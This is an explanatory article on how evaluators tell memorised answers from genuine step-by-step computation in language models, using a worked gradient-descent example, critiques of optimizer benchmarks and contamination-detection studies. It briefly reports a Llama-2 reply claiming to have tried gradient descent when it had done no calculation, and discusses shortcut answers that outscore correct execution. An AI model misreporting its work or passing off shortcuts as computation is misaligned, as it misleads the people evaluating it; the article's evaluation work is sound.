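# Telling memorised procedure from real computation when language models do numerical tasks

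## What it means to know a method and to compute with it

People use large language models, the text-producing programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for numerical work such as checking accounts, fitting a line to data, and carrying a formula through several rounds. When a model gives the right number, it may have carried out the calculation on the figures in the question, reproduced an answer from its training data, or taken a shortcut that happened to give the same result. The difference matters because it affects whether the model can solve the next problem. Adding by carrying digits works for any two numbers, but a program that looks up finished sums in a list fails when the sum it needs isn't there.

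### How a model comes to know a method

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights) learns to predict what comes next in text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts the amount of text at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, or word-sized pieces, from books, code repositories, web pages and archives. Post-training then turns the network into something that answers questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers train it on chosen examples and reward desirable outputs. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the output is correct.

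A trained model writes one token at a time. It reads the question, assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Each pass through the network has a fixed depth, so the model can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before it produces the next token. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) conclude from results in complexity theory that a single pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose number of steps grows with the problem. A model can get round this limit by writing intermediate steps and reading them back. These steps are its written working, also called chain of thought, and developers now train many models to produce a great deal of it.

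Most developers disclose little about their pretraining text, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a full breakdown. Of 5.93 trillion tokens, 805 billion come from academic PDFs, 409 billion from code on GitHub and 152 billion from web pages about mathematics. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, must appear many times in such a collection, in explanations, formulas and working code. A model trained on such text will therefore have learned about the method before any test of it.

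### A line through two points

A small example of the method is fitting a line y = wx + b to the points (1, 3) and (2, 5). The parameters are the slope w and the height b at x = 0. If we start with w = 1 and b = 0, the line predicts 1 and 2 where the targets are 3 and 5, so the errors (prediction minus target) are −2 and −3.

The loss is a number that says how far the predictions are from the targets, and lower is better. Mean squared error, a common choice of loss, is the average of the squared errors, here (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5. The gradient contains one slope for each parameter, and each slope says how steeply the loss rises as that parameter rises. For mean squared error, the slope for w is twice the average of error times x, and the slope for b is twice the average error. With two points the 2 cancels, which leaves:

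- slope for w: (−2 × 1) + (−3 × 2) = −8
- slope for b: (−2) + (−3) = −5

Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter a little lowers the loss. An update rule is a formula that turns the current parameters into the next ones. The rule in gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the current parameters. The learning rate is a fixed number that controls the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and b becomes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The procedure then repeats from the new line.

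| Steps taken | w | b | Errors | Loss | Gradient (w, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2, −3 | 6.5 | −8, −5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.7, −0.9 | 0.65 | −2.5, −1.6 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.66 | −0.29, −0.24 | about 0.071 | −0.77, −0.53 |

An ordinary program that follows the same procedure prints exactly these values in this order. That sequence is the reference run, and an evaluator can compare a model's answer with it line by line.

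Google's *Linear regression* lesson, part of a public online course, works through a closely related problem. It fits a line to the weight and fuel economy of seven cars, starting with both parameters at zero and using a learning rate of 0.01. The lesson prints the parameters and the loss for six iterations, over which the loss falls from 303.71 to 42.17.

### Five ways of answering

When an evaluator asks a model for w and b after some number of steps, the model can produce a reply in at least five ways.

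One is answer recall, producing a stored result without working it out from the inputs. A model with Google's lesson in its training text could give 170.84 as the loss for the cars after one update without multiplying anything. Contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data, makes this possible. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation narrowly, as near-exact reproduction of a text that succeeds only if the wording changes little. Recall in this sense is brittle, because the stored numbers are useless if, for example, the second point changes from (2, 5) to (2, 6).

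A model can also take a shortcut that skips the stated procedure but still gives a right or nearly right answer. In the two-point problem, y rises by 2 when x rises by 1, and the line y = 2x + 1 passes through both points with zero loss. Gradient descent slowly approaches that line. After a hundred steps, the reference run has reached about w = 2.04 and b = 0.94, so an evaluator who allows an error of 0.1 would accept "w = 2, b = 1" from a model that had computed no gradient. The shortcut fails after two steps, when w has already overshot 2 but b is only 0.66, because those values are hard to guess just from knowing that w and b should approach 2 and 1.

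*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about where a shortcut like this comes from. It estimates how much each of 5 million pretraining documents raised or lowered the probability of a model's replies to a set of questions, for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. One task was to find the slope between two points. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one. One of these documents is a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x and then works out the intercept, b. Given (1, 3) and (2, 5), it returns y = 2x + 1.

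Stored answers played a much smaller part in these mathematical questions than in factual ones. Ruis and colleagues looked for each answer in the 500 most influential documents. With the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones; with the larger model, they found it for 30% and none. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which fits a reusable procedure better than stored results. The study covered only a sample of the pretraining text and left out post-training, so influential documents outside the sample could change these findings. Its tasks were also easy, and the models already solved them at least 80% of the time. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that a model looks answers up just because its training set is huge.

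Knowing the steps of a method is procedural knowledge, and a model can have it and still get the numbers wrong. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, points out that a model can memorise an algorithm as a description of its steps or as a behaviour, in which case the network carries out the algorithm itself. A model that has memorised only the description might state the update rule for the two-point problem correctly, then update w first and use the new w to compute the slope for b. It would then give b = 0.26 after one step, where the reference run has 0.5.

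In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, the model described the procedure correctly and gave a correct worked example using the same two numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pattern the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm, often as runnable code, but makes mistakes when it has to track the changing values of the variables itself. Running the code in an ordinary interpreter avoids the problem.

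The gap also appears outside arithmetic. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on defining and using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. For recognising examples, the paper reports a failure rate of 55% on a scale where 100% means guessing, so the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of the items.

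These results, from models of 2024 and 2025, show that a model can state a method correctly and still fail to carry it out, but not that this failure is inevitable. Zhang argues that the design of language models makes reliable execution impossible, but the argument covers only models without tools or an explicit scaffold of intermediate steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that systems trained to write out their working at length solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025.

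Execution here means carrying out the stated steps on the given inputs so that each intermediate value follows from the last. In the two-point problem, a model would find errors of −2 and −3, derive −8 and −5 from them, move to 1.8 and 0.5, and calculate new errors from there. Researchers who asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to run gradient descent were asking it to execute a familiar rule. But familiarity can reduce how much a model has to work out. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen 3 school-maths problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason step by step through the next problem, while the second may be closer to completing a familiar pattern.

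The last way to answer is to execute a rule that appears only in the prompt. For example, the evaluator can keep the points and the learning rate but swap the slopes, so that w moves by the slope for b and b moves by the slope for w. One step then gives w = 1.5 and b = 0.8. The arithmetic is no harder, but a model that reverts to ordinary gradient descent will answer w = 1.8 and b = 0.5.

*MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of students' systematic mistakes in mathematics, suggests that unfamiliar rules are harder to follow. Models solved 65.7% of its problems. Their accuracy was 40.5% when they had to predict how a student using a particular wrong procedure would answer a different type of problem, or 46.5% in a version with steps. Some of that drop may be unrelated to computing ability, since post-training encourages models to correct mistakes and the task requires them to reproduce one.

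### What a correct answer can show

A model can legitimately use a method it learned in training, just as engineers use gradient descent after learning it from textbooks. Whether a test is fair depends on what its score is supposed to mean. If a company wants a model to explain gradient descent to students, procedural knowledge is most of what the model needs. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can apply an unpublished update rule needs evidence that it can carry out a procedure given in the prompt, and a high score on textbook problems provides very little of that evidence.

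Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, and found that this decision is often left vague. They recommend that evaluators define the ability in question, say what it excludes (reasoning, for instance, excludes repeating memorised answers) and measure its parts separately. They also warn that success on exam questions with numbers chosen for people without calculators does not predict success on larger numbers. The two-point problem has the same weakness, because its inputs are tiny whole numbers and a reader can spot the resulting line at a glance.

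Exact-match scoring makes it even harder to tell recall from execution. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with the expected answer, and 40.7% used it alone. If a model answers the two-step question with "w = 2.05, b = 0.66", it could have either recalled a worked solution or executed the method. The loss alone is even weaker evidence, because different lines can have the same loss. For example, w = 2.2 and b = 1.5 also give 0.65, the value after one step of the reference run. Wrong answers are often more informative. An answer of w = 2, b = 1 suggests that the model took the shortcut, while w = 2.6, b = 1 suggests that it used the first gradient twice.

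This difficulty is older than today's language models. *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) trained a small neural network to read short Python programs one character at a time and write the number each would print. The network was not given the meaning of "+" or the fact that 7 follows 6. On the simpler task of adding two nine-digit numbers, it reached 99% accuracy.

The two authors then criticised their own result. They wrote that predicting every output perfectly would require a full grasp of the operations, but that a network could predict imperfectly in many ways and lean heavily on memorisation. They gave two examples. A network could add column by column and ignore the carries, which gives the right answer for 412 + 365 but 772 instead of 782 for 417 + 365. Or it could memorise all sums of two-digit numbers and split longer numbers into pairs. Neither method alone explains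 99% accuracy on nine-digit sums, since roughly half the columns in a long random sum receive a carry. The network's errors on programs, however, are consistent with a shortcut. For 16 × 3071, which is 49,136, four versions of the network answered 49,336, 48,676, 57,026 and 49,626. All four answers end in the correct 6 and are roughly the right size, which is what a rule for the last digit plus an estimate would produce.

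The scoring was also lenient. Whenever the network predicted a digit, Zaremba and Sutskever supplied the correct digits before it, so an early mistake could not affect later digits. They had kept the exact test programs out of the training set, so the network could not have recalled whole test items. It could still have used either of the false addition methods, because the training and test programs came from the same generator with the same settings. They wrote that they did not know how far the network relied on memorisation, and proposed to find out with test problems very different from its training problems.

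## When a model is asked to run gradient descent

In *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, Guo, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2023) at National Taiwan University asked GPT-3.5 to run gradient descent in conversation, one step at a time, and compared its final loss with that of an ordinary program. The two losses were nearly equal. The model did badly at hill climbing, another optimization method, and Guo and colleagues concluded that its ability came mainly from pretraining and much less from the instructions in the prompt.

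GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its scores matter little now. The conclusion matters more, because it would mean that models can run procedures they know from training but struggle with new ones, though the experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Four tasks and three scores

Each problem had a list of target numbers between 0 and 10, such as (2, 6, 0), and a list of starting guesses. The guesses were the parameters, and the loss was the average squared difference between guesses and targets. The number of guesses, d, was 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48. The model first wrote out the loss formula and then tried to reduce the loss by one of four methods:

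- Gradient descent: compute the gradient and update the guesses with a given learning rate (0.1 in the published prompt).
- Hill climbing: list every neighbour of the current guesses, meaning every list that differs by 1 in a single place, then calculate the loss of each and move to the best.
- Grid search: list every combination of whole numbers in a given range and pick the one with the lowest loss.
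- Black-box search: propose new guesses from earlier guesses and their losses, with no method prescribed.

Grid search takes a single pass, and the other runs lasted ten rounds. Guo and colleagues ran every problem five times at a temperature of 0.8, a setting at which the model picks its tokens partly at random. They used GPT-3.5 for most of the work and GPT-4 for some comparisons. For each problem they calculated three scores, averaged over the five runs:

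- goal metric = (starting loss − final loss) / starting loss
- policy metric = (final loss − reference loss) / reference loss
- uncertainty metric = (final loss − mean final loss)²

The reference loss is the loss at the end of the reference run. A goal metric of 1 means the model removed all the loss. A policy metric of 0 means the model ended with the same loss as the program. Guo and colleagues take a negative value as a sign that the model did better than the program. The uncertainty metric is 0 if all five runs end with the same loss.

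The policy metric stayed close to zero at every size in gradient descent, falling below zero at d = 6, but was well above zero in hill climbing. In black-box search, GPT-3.5 did well with three variables, and GPT-4 did well with three and six. Both got worse as the number of variables grew.

### Familiarity or workload

The inference about pretraining depends on the contrast between gradient descent and hill climbing. Guo and colleagues describe hill climbing as a set of rules the model had not seen before, which is doubtful, since textbooks teach it too. Hill climbing also takes much more work. With d variables, a gradient step requires one short calculation per variable, while a hill-climbing step requires computing the loss at all 2d neighbours. For 48 variables, that means 96 losses, each a sum of 48 squares, and writing out the neighbours alone takes 4,608 numbers. A model that knew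 both methods equally well would therefore still make more mistakes in hill climbing. A fairer comparison would keep the arithmetic the same and change only the rule, as swapping the slopes does in the two-point problem.

Grid search also poses a problem for the inference, because the best combination is easy to find without a search, by taking the allowed value closest to each target. Guo and colleagues were surprised by the model's respectable results, given how fast the number of combinations grows. With only two allowed values per variable, 24 variables have 16.8 million combinations, too many for any model to list in a reply. A good score on a large grid would therefore be evidence of a shortcut.

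The policy metric also penalises the two methods differently. It divides by the reference loss, so the same excess loss raises the metric more when the reference run ends closer to zero. Suppose the targets are (2, 6, 0) and the starting guesses are (2, 3, 4). Seven hill-climbing steps reach the targets exactly, so a reference run that stops there has a loss of zero. Ten gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 still leave a loss of about 2.1. If a model ends hill climbing with one guess off by 1, its loss is 0.33 too high, and the metric has no finite value because the reference loss is zero. In gradient descent, the same excess loss gives a metric of 0.16.

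Guo and colleagues also excluded what they call "excessively biased results" so that a few poor runs would not distort the averages. They don't give a cut-off or say how many runs they dropped. With five runs per problem, dropping even one can change the score substantially. If four runs score 0 and one scores 5, the average is 1, but without the bad run it is 0. A test of execution should include the runs in which the model failed to carry out the procedure.

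Even good gradient-descent scores mean little on the larger problems. The loss adds up the squared differences and divides by d, so each slope contains a factor of 1/d and the steps shrink as d grows. The table assumes the loss formula and learning rate in the published prompts.

| Variables | Loss removed by ten exact steps | Policy metric of a model that never moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 2.97 |
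| 6 | 49% | 0.97 |
| 12 | 29% | 0.40 |
| 24 | 15% | 0.18 |
| 48 | 8% | 0.09 |

With 48 variables, a model that repeated its starting guesses ten times would score 0.09, which is hard to tell from zero on a graph. Guo and colleagues treat the fall in the goal metric as problems grew as a decline in performance, but the metric would also have fallen if the model had run gradient descent exactly.

In a sample conversation in the paper, the policy metric is lenient enough to score two wrong steps in a row as close agreement with the program. The targets are (2, 6, 0) and the guesses are (2, 3, 4). The first guess already equals its target, so a correct step leaves it unchanged and gives (2, 3.2, 3.73). The model answers (1.92, 3.05, 3.94), which is wrong in all three values but has a policy metric of only 0.11. Its next answer, (1.81, 3.12, 3.41), moves the first guess further from its target,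 yet the metric falls to 0.05. These numbers may only illustrate the format, since some of the losses in the paper's black-box example do not fit the stated formula either.

### When a wrong answer scores best

Gradient descent from a fixed start with a fixed learning rate has only one correct sequence of values. A model that follows the rule exactly ends with the same loss as the program, so a lower loss is as much a sign of error as a higher one. This is easy to check on the two-point problem, which has a starting loss of 6.5. The table shows scores for the correct first step and four wrong answers.

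| Answer after "one step" | w | b | Loss | Goal metric | Policy metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Jump to the best line | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Learning rate of 0.15 instead of 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.0125 | 0.998 | −0.98 |
| New w used to compute the slope for b | 1.8 | 0.26 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Another line with the same loss | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 |

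A loss cannot be negative, so the lowest possible policy metric is −1. The model that jumps to w = 2, b = 1 scores −1 without computing a gradient. It also gets the highest possible goal metric and, if it gives the same answer every time, an uncertainty metric of zero. It therefore does at least as well on all three metrics as a model that follows the instructions.

This casts doubt on the result at d = 6, where GPT-3.5 appeared to beat the program. The paper does not explain how a model following the same rule could do better. One possible cause is the common algebra mistake of omitting the factor of 1/d. This makes the steps six times too large, so after ten steps only about 1% of the loss remains, compared with 51% in the reference run. That gives a policy metric of −0.98, and a few such runs could pull an average below zero. The model could also have jumped part of the way to the targets,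 which are visible in the loss formula.

GPT-4 produced a similar result with self-consistency, where the model answers several times and the most frequent answer is used. With five answers per step, its results varied less and its policy metric at d = 6 was negative. Guo and colleagues call this significant outperformance. But when repeated answers agree on an incorrect step, the model is more likely to be making the same mistake each time. Guo and colleagues kept their interpretation in the workshop paper they presented in August 2024, and Tsai, one of the four researchers, repeats it in a 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained*.

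Guo and colleagues' interpretation of the uncertainty metric has a similar problem. Final losses varied more on small problems, and they suggest that the model has a "richer solution space" there. That could be true for black-box search, where many next guesses are reasonable. But in gradient descent, if five runs from the same start end with five different losses, at least four of them contain an error or a difference in rounding.

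### Scoring each step

To check whether a model followed the rule, an evaluator can ask it to write down the gradient, the new parameters and the new loss at every step, and compare each number with the reference run. A difference in either direction counts as an error if it is larger than a stated rounding tolerance. This check catches all four wrong answers in the table. The jump to the best line misses the correct w by 0.2 and b by 0.5, and the line with the same loss misses them by 0.4 and 1.

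The right tolerance depends on the problem. In the two-point problem, the parameters need no more than two decimals for the first two steps, so a model's values should match the reference run exactly. After the third step, the exact values are w = 2.127 and b = 0.713, and a model that rounds to two decimals can be off by up to 0.005 in each. Because the slope for w is 5w + 3b − 13, the next slope can then be off by 0.04 even if the model makes no other error. An evaluator can calculate these limits in advance, or avoid most of the discrepancy by telling the model how many decimals to keep and rounding the reference run the same way.

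One early mistake makes every later number differ from the reference run, so it helps to also compare each step with the correct next step from the model's own previous values. The model that used the new w too early reached w = 1.8, b = 0.26. If its next step is correct from those values, it has slipped once, but if it makes the same substitution again, it is following a different rule. The final loss alone does not distinguish a single slip from a different rule.

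The tolerance must also be smaller than the gap between the reference run's values and those produced by any shortcut the evaluator wants to exclude. That gap narrows as the run goes on, so early steps are a better test of whether a model computes gradients. The model could still match the reference perfectly by recalling the answer, so the problem must use numbers that are new to it.

### When a program computes the loss

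Scoring by outcome makes more sense when only the outcome matters. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), in which the model proposes values and a program calculates their loss. In one experiment they fitted a line to 50 noisy points, starting from five random pairs of w and b between 10 and 20. The prompt listed the best 20 pairs so far with their losses and asked for a new pair with a lower loss. In each round they collected up to eight proposals, had the program score them and added them to the pairs already tried.

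They explain that they kept the formula out of the prompt because a model can often calculate the solution directly from it. Guo and colleagues' gradient-descent prompts have this weakness. Their formula for three variables contains the terms (ŷ₁ − 2)², (ŷ₂ − 6)² and (ŷ₃ − 0)², where each ŷ is a guess, so the best guesses are plainly 2, 6 and 0. In their published black-box example, the function is meant to be unknown, but it appears in full at the top of the same conversation.

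When the true values in the OPRO experiment were w = 15 and b = 14, inside the starting range, GPT-4 found the best pair after an average of 4 rounds, having tried 17 different pairs. When they were w = 36 and b = −1, it needed about 50 rounds and 116 pairs. Yang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was particularly good at continuing a trend. If the loss fell as the pairs went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 would often propose (8, 4).

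This is evidence that a model can choose a promising guess from a list of scored examples, but we can infer very little from it about whether the model can compute a loss or a gradient. The program did that arithmetic correctly every time, and only the best pairs stayed in the prompt, so a bad proposal wasted time but did no other harm. When the models did the arithmetic themselves, they often got it wrong. Yang and colleagues report that the models would make up a value for the function at some point, such as 15 at (5, 3). In the two-point problem, w = 2, b = 1 would rightly count as a complete success under OPRO, because the aim is to find the lowest loss by any route.

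Smaller models sometimes failed even at this part of the work. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) tried the same experiment with Meta's Llama-2-13B. The reply they print contains a statement that the model has tried gradient descent without success and a request for the user to provide a better pair. The prompt gave no formula from which to derive a gradient, and the reply contains no calculation, so the model had named gradient descent without carrying it out.

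Zekri, Benechehab and Redko (2024), in *Can LLMs predict the convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, found the right end point without computing new gradients. They first ran stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data, and gave the successive parameter values to a Llama-2 model as a series of numbers. From the probabilities the model assigned to the next digits, they estimated how likely each value was to follow another. A program then used these estimates to move step by step from new starting points and reached the same minimum as gradient descent. A score based only on the end point would not distinguish this method from gradient descent.

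### What newer models do

Most later studies use something like OPRO's division of labour, so they test search more than execution. Their results on problem size mostly agree with those of 2023. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) compares language models with classical methods on four standard functions with 2, 5 and 10 variables. The language models did substantially worse overall, and their performance generally declined as variables were added, although the Discus function was a partial exception. *SAS-Prompt* (2025) reports the opposite for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did particularly well with eight variables. Its comparison includes ordinary gradient descent, but the test functions have many local dips where gradient descent easily gets stuck, so it is fairly easy to score well against it there.

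*Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (September 2026) comes closest to testing the claim about pretraining. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff gave three Anthropic models up to 120 scored guesses on each of five well-known test functions. They also made a disguised version of each function by reordering, flipping and stretching its axes and rescaling its output, so that a remembered solution would no longer be correct. The table shows how far the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, remained from the best possible value when it proposed one point at a time. The last column is for Bayesian optimisation, a classical method that fits a statistical model to the scored points and uses it to choose the next one.

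| Function (variables) | Opus 5, plain | Opus 5, disguised | Bayesian optimisation, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2) | 0.0000004 | 0.000001 | 0.0012 |
| Hartmann-3 (3) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |
| Ackley (5) | 0 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Rastrigin (5) | 0 | 8.4 | 20.3 |
| Hartmann-6 (6) | 0.000002 | 0.024 | 0.075 |

Partway through a run, the models often named the function in their written working. On the undisguised versions, the distance from the best value then tended to fall by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that the model had recalled the solution and gone straight to it. For Ackley and Rastrigin, the solution is also at the centre of the search range, so trying the middle would have worked too. The disguise made little difference to Bayesian optimisation, so it had not simply made the functions harder.

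This comparison shows that pretraining mattered a great deal, and it is much better evidence than the comparison between gradient descent and hill climbing because the task stayed the same. "Dominates" would still be too strong, because Opus 5 beat Bayesian optimisation on all five disguised functions in this setting, with much less help from memory. It also remained better on small problems. The disguise hardly mattered with two or three variables, but it did with five or six. Since the larger problems use different functions, the number of variables may not be the only reason. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) guards against recognition differently, by using 100 two-variable functions built from random combinations of elementary ones.

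Models can now handle far more variables than GPT-3.5 could, at least on some problems. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview the full formula for dividing a power budget among radio channels and asked for the best allocation. They scored whether each answer was valid (the right number of values, within budget) and, separately, whether a valid answer was optimal within a stated tolerance of 0.0001. In a single attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers about half the time with 90 channels. Gemini gave valid answers more than half the time with up to about 170 channels, but it found no optimal allocation with 190 or more. With up to five attempts and feedback on its errors, Gemini gave valid answers more than 90% of the time with 200 channels.

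An invalid answer can still be close to the reference solution. The correct method, water-filling, finds a single number called the water level and subtracts each channel's noise value from it to get that channel's power, or assigns zero power if the result would be negative. In one problem with 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini allocated 60.45, so the validity score counted the whole answer as a failure. Guo and Bereyhi print its first few values next to the correct ones: 0.5950 against 0.5906, 0.0835 against 0.0790, 0.6618 against 0.6574 and 0.7147 against 0.7102. Each is too high by 0.0044 or 0.0045. This pattern would be expected if the model used the right method but made one numerical error that set the water level slightly too high and carried through to every channel.

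## Checking whether the problems were in the training data

A model that matches the reference run could have recalled the answer. To check, evaluators search the training text for the questions or test the model for signs that it has seen them before. These checks are fairly good at finding copied questions, worse at finding reworded ones, and almost useless for detecting training on other problems that use the same method.

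### Copies, duplicates and practice

A test item has leaked if the training data contains a copy of the question, usually with its answer. For the two-point problem, the copy could be a web page that fits a line to (1, 3) and (2, 5) from the same starting values with the same learning rate and gives w = 1.8, b = 0.5 after one step.

A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test item, but the same method or insight solves both. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the practical criterion that learning to solve the training item must be enough to solve the test item. The training item can therefore pose a more general task. For the two-point problem, a story about a shop whose sales rose from 3 to 5 would count, and so would a program that fits a line to any set of points by gradient descent. The story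 has the same numbers and answer as the test item, so a model could recall the answer, whereas the program supplies only the method.

Heavy practice means the training data has many problems of the same type, such as thousands of line-fitting exercises with different points. Nwadike and colleagues discuss this as task contamination and consider it less severe than leaked test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call it training on the test task and say it is "not a malpractice". There is no sharp line between practice and semantic duplicates, because a single exercise with different numbers may be enough to teach the method.

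### Searching the training text

The oldest check requires access to the whole training corpus. The evaluator breaks each test question into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and looks for the same runs in the corpus. OpenAI used runs of 8 words for GPT-2 and 13 for GPT-3, according to *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination* (Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024).

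On numerical problems, this check can flag questions that weren't in the training data and miss ones that were. Suppose every question in a test begins "Use gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 to fit a line to the points". Because that opening is 16 words long, a 13-word filter would flag any other question that shares it, whatever the points are. The filter would also miss a copy of the two-point problem that states the task in a different order.

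Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such filters miss in the public training data for Olmo 3. They searched a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They turned every passage and every test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each question and each of five training datasets, they then took 100 passages from the most similar 0.1% and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether each was a semantic duplicate. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the passages flagged as duplicates.

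They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran the duplicate pairs through the filters that developers had described for recent models, along with some standard ones.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
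| GPT-3 (13 matching words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining text and the first Gemini model missed some duplicates. But a manual check found that this model also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, a batch of 100 unrelated passages would produce at least one false match 99.7% of the time, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how well the second model removed false matches. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates.

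The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

Some developers now combine several kinds of search. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matching, near-duplicate retrieval and an assessment of meaning. This is practical for a small training set that the developer owns. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to test the model instead.

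### Measuring how probable the model finds the question

Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. A likelihood test therefore compares the probability of a test question with that of altered copies or other text. The evaluator needs the model's token probabilities, which are available for models with public weights but often not for commercial ones.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tried a likelihood test called DPCC on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math. The developers of both models report training on questions from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). DPCC measures the share of a benchmark's questions that are more probable under the model than over 90% of their altered copies. A benchmark counts as contaminated if that share exceeds 0.85. The highest share was 0.73, for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH, so the test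 missed all four known cases of contamination. Rewording the questions lowered that share to 0.19.

Further training can also hide the evidence. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with solutions from a stronger model. They then scored ten detection methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen leaked question above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Three simple likelihood tests reached about 73%. A fourth method reached 89%, but it assumes the evaluator knows what kind of data the developer used.

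Next, they gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems. Detection got worse, but the model still averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained the same way without the leaked questions. In a separate experiment, they added the leaked questions and solutions at the very end of training, and most detection methods did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, which removed the difference these methods rely on.

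### Cutting off the question

An evaluator can also show the model the beginning of a question and see whether it writes the rest. This requires only the model's output, but the evaluator must be able to make the model continue the text instead of replying to it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the words before 2²⁴ in the original question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama wrote a different question.

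The table shows how often each model exactly completed a question after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. This contrast is hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of contamination for Qwen3-8B.

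If the evaluator shows too much of the question, a model can guess the rest. With 80% of each question visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 5 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an exam held after the model's release, and Llama completed 3. A question about two points that breaks off after "(1, 3) and (2," has the same weakness, since 5 is a natural guess.

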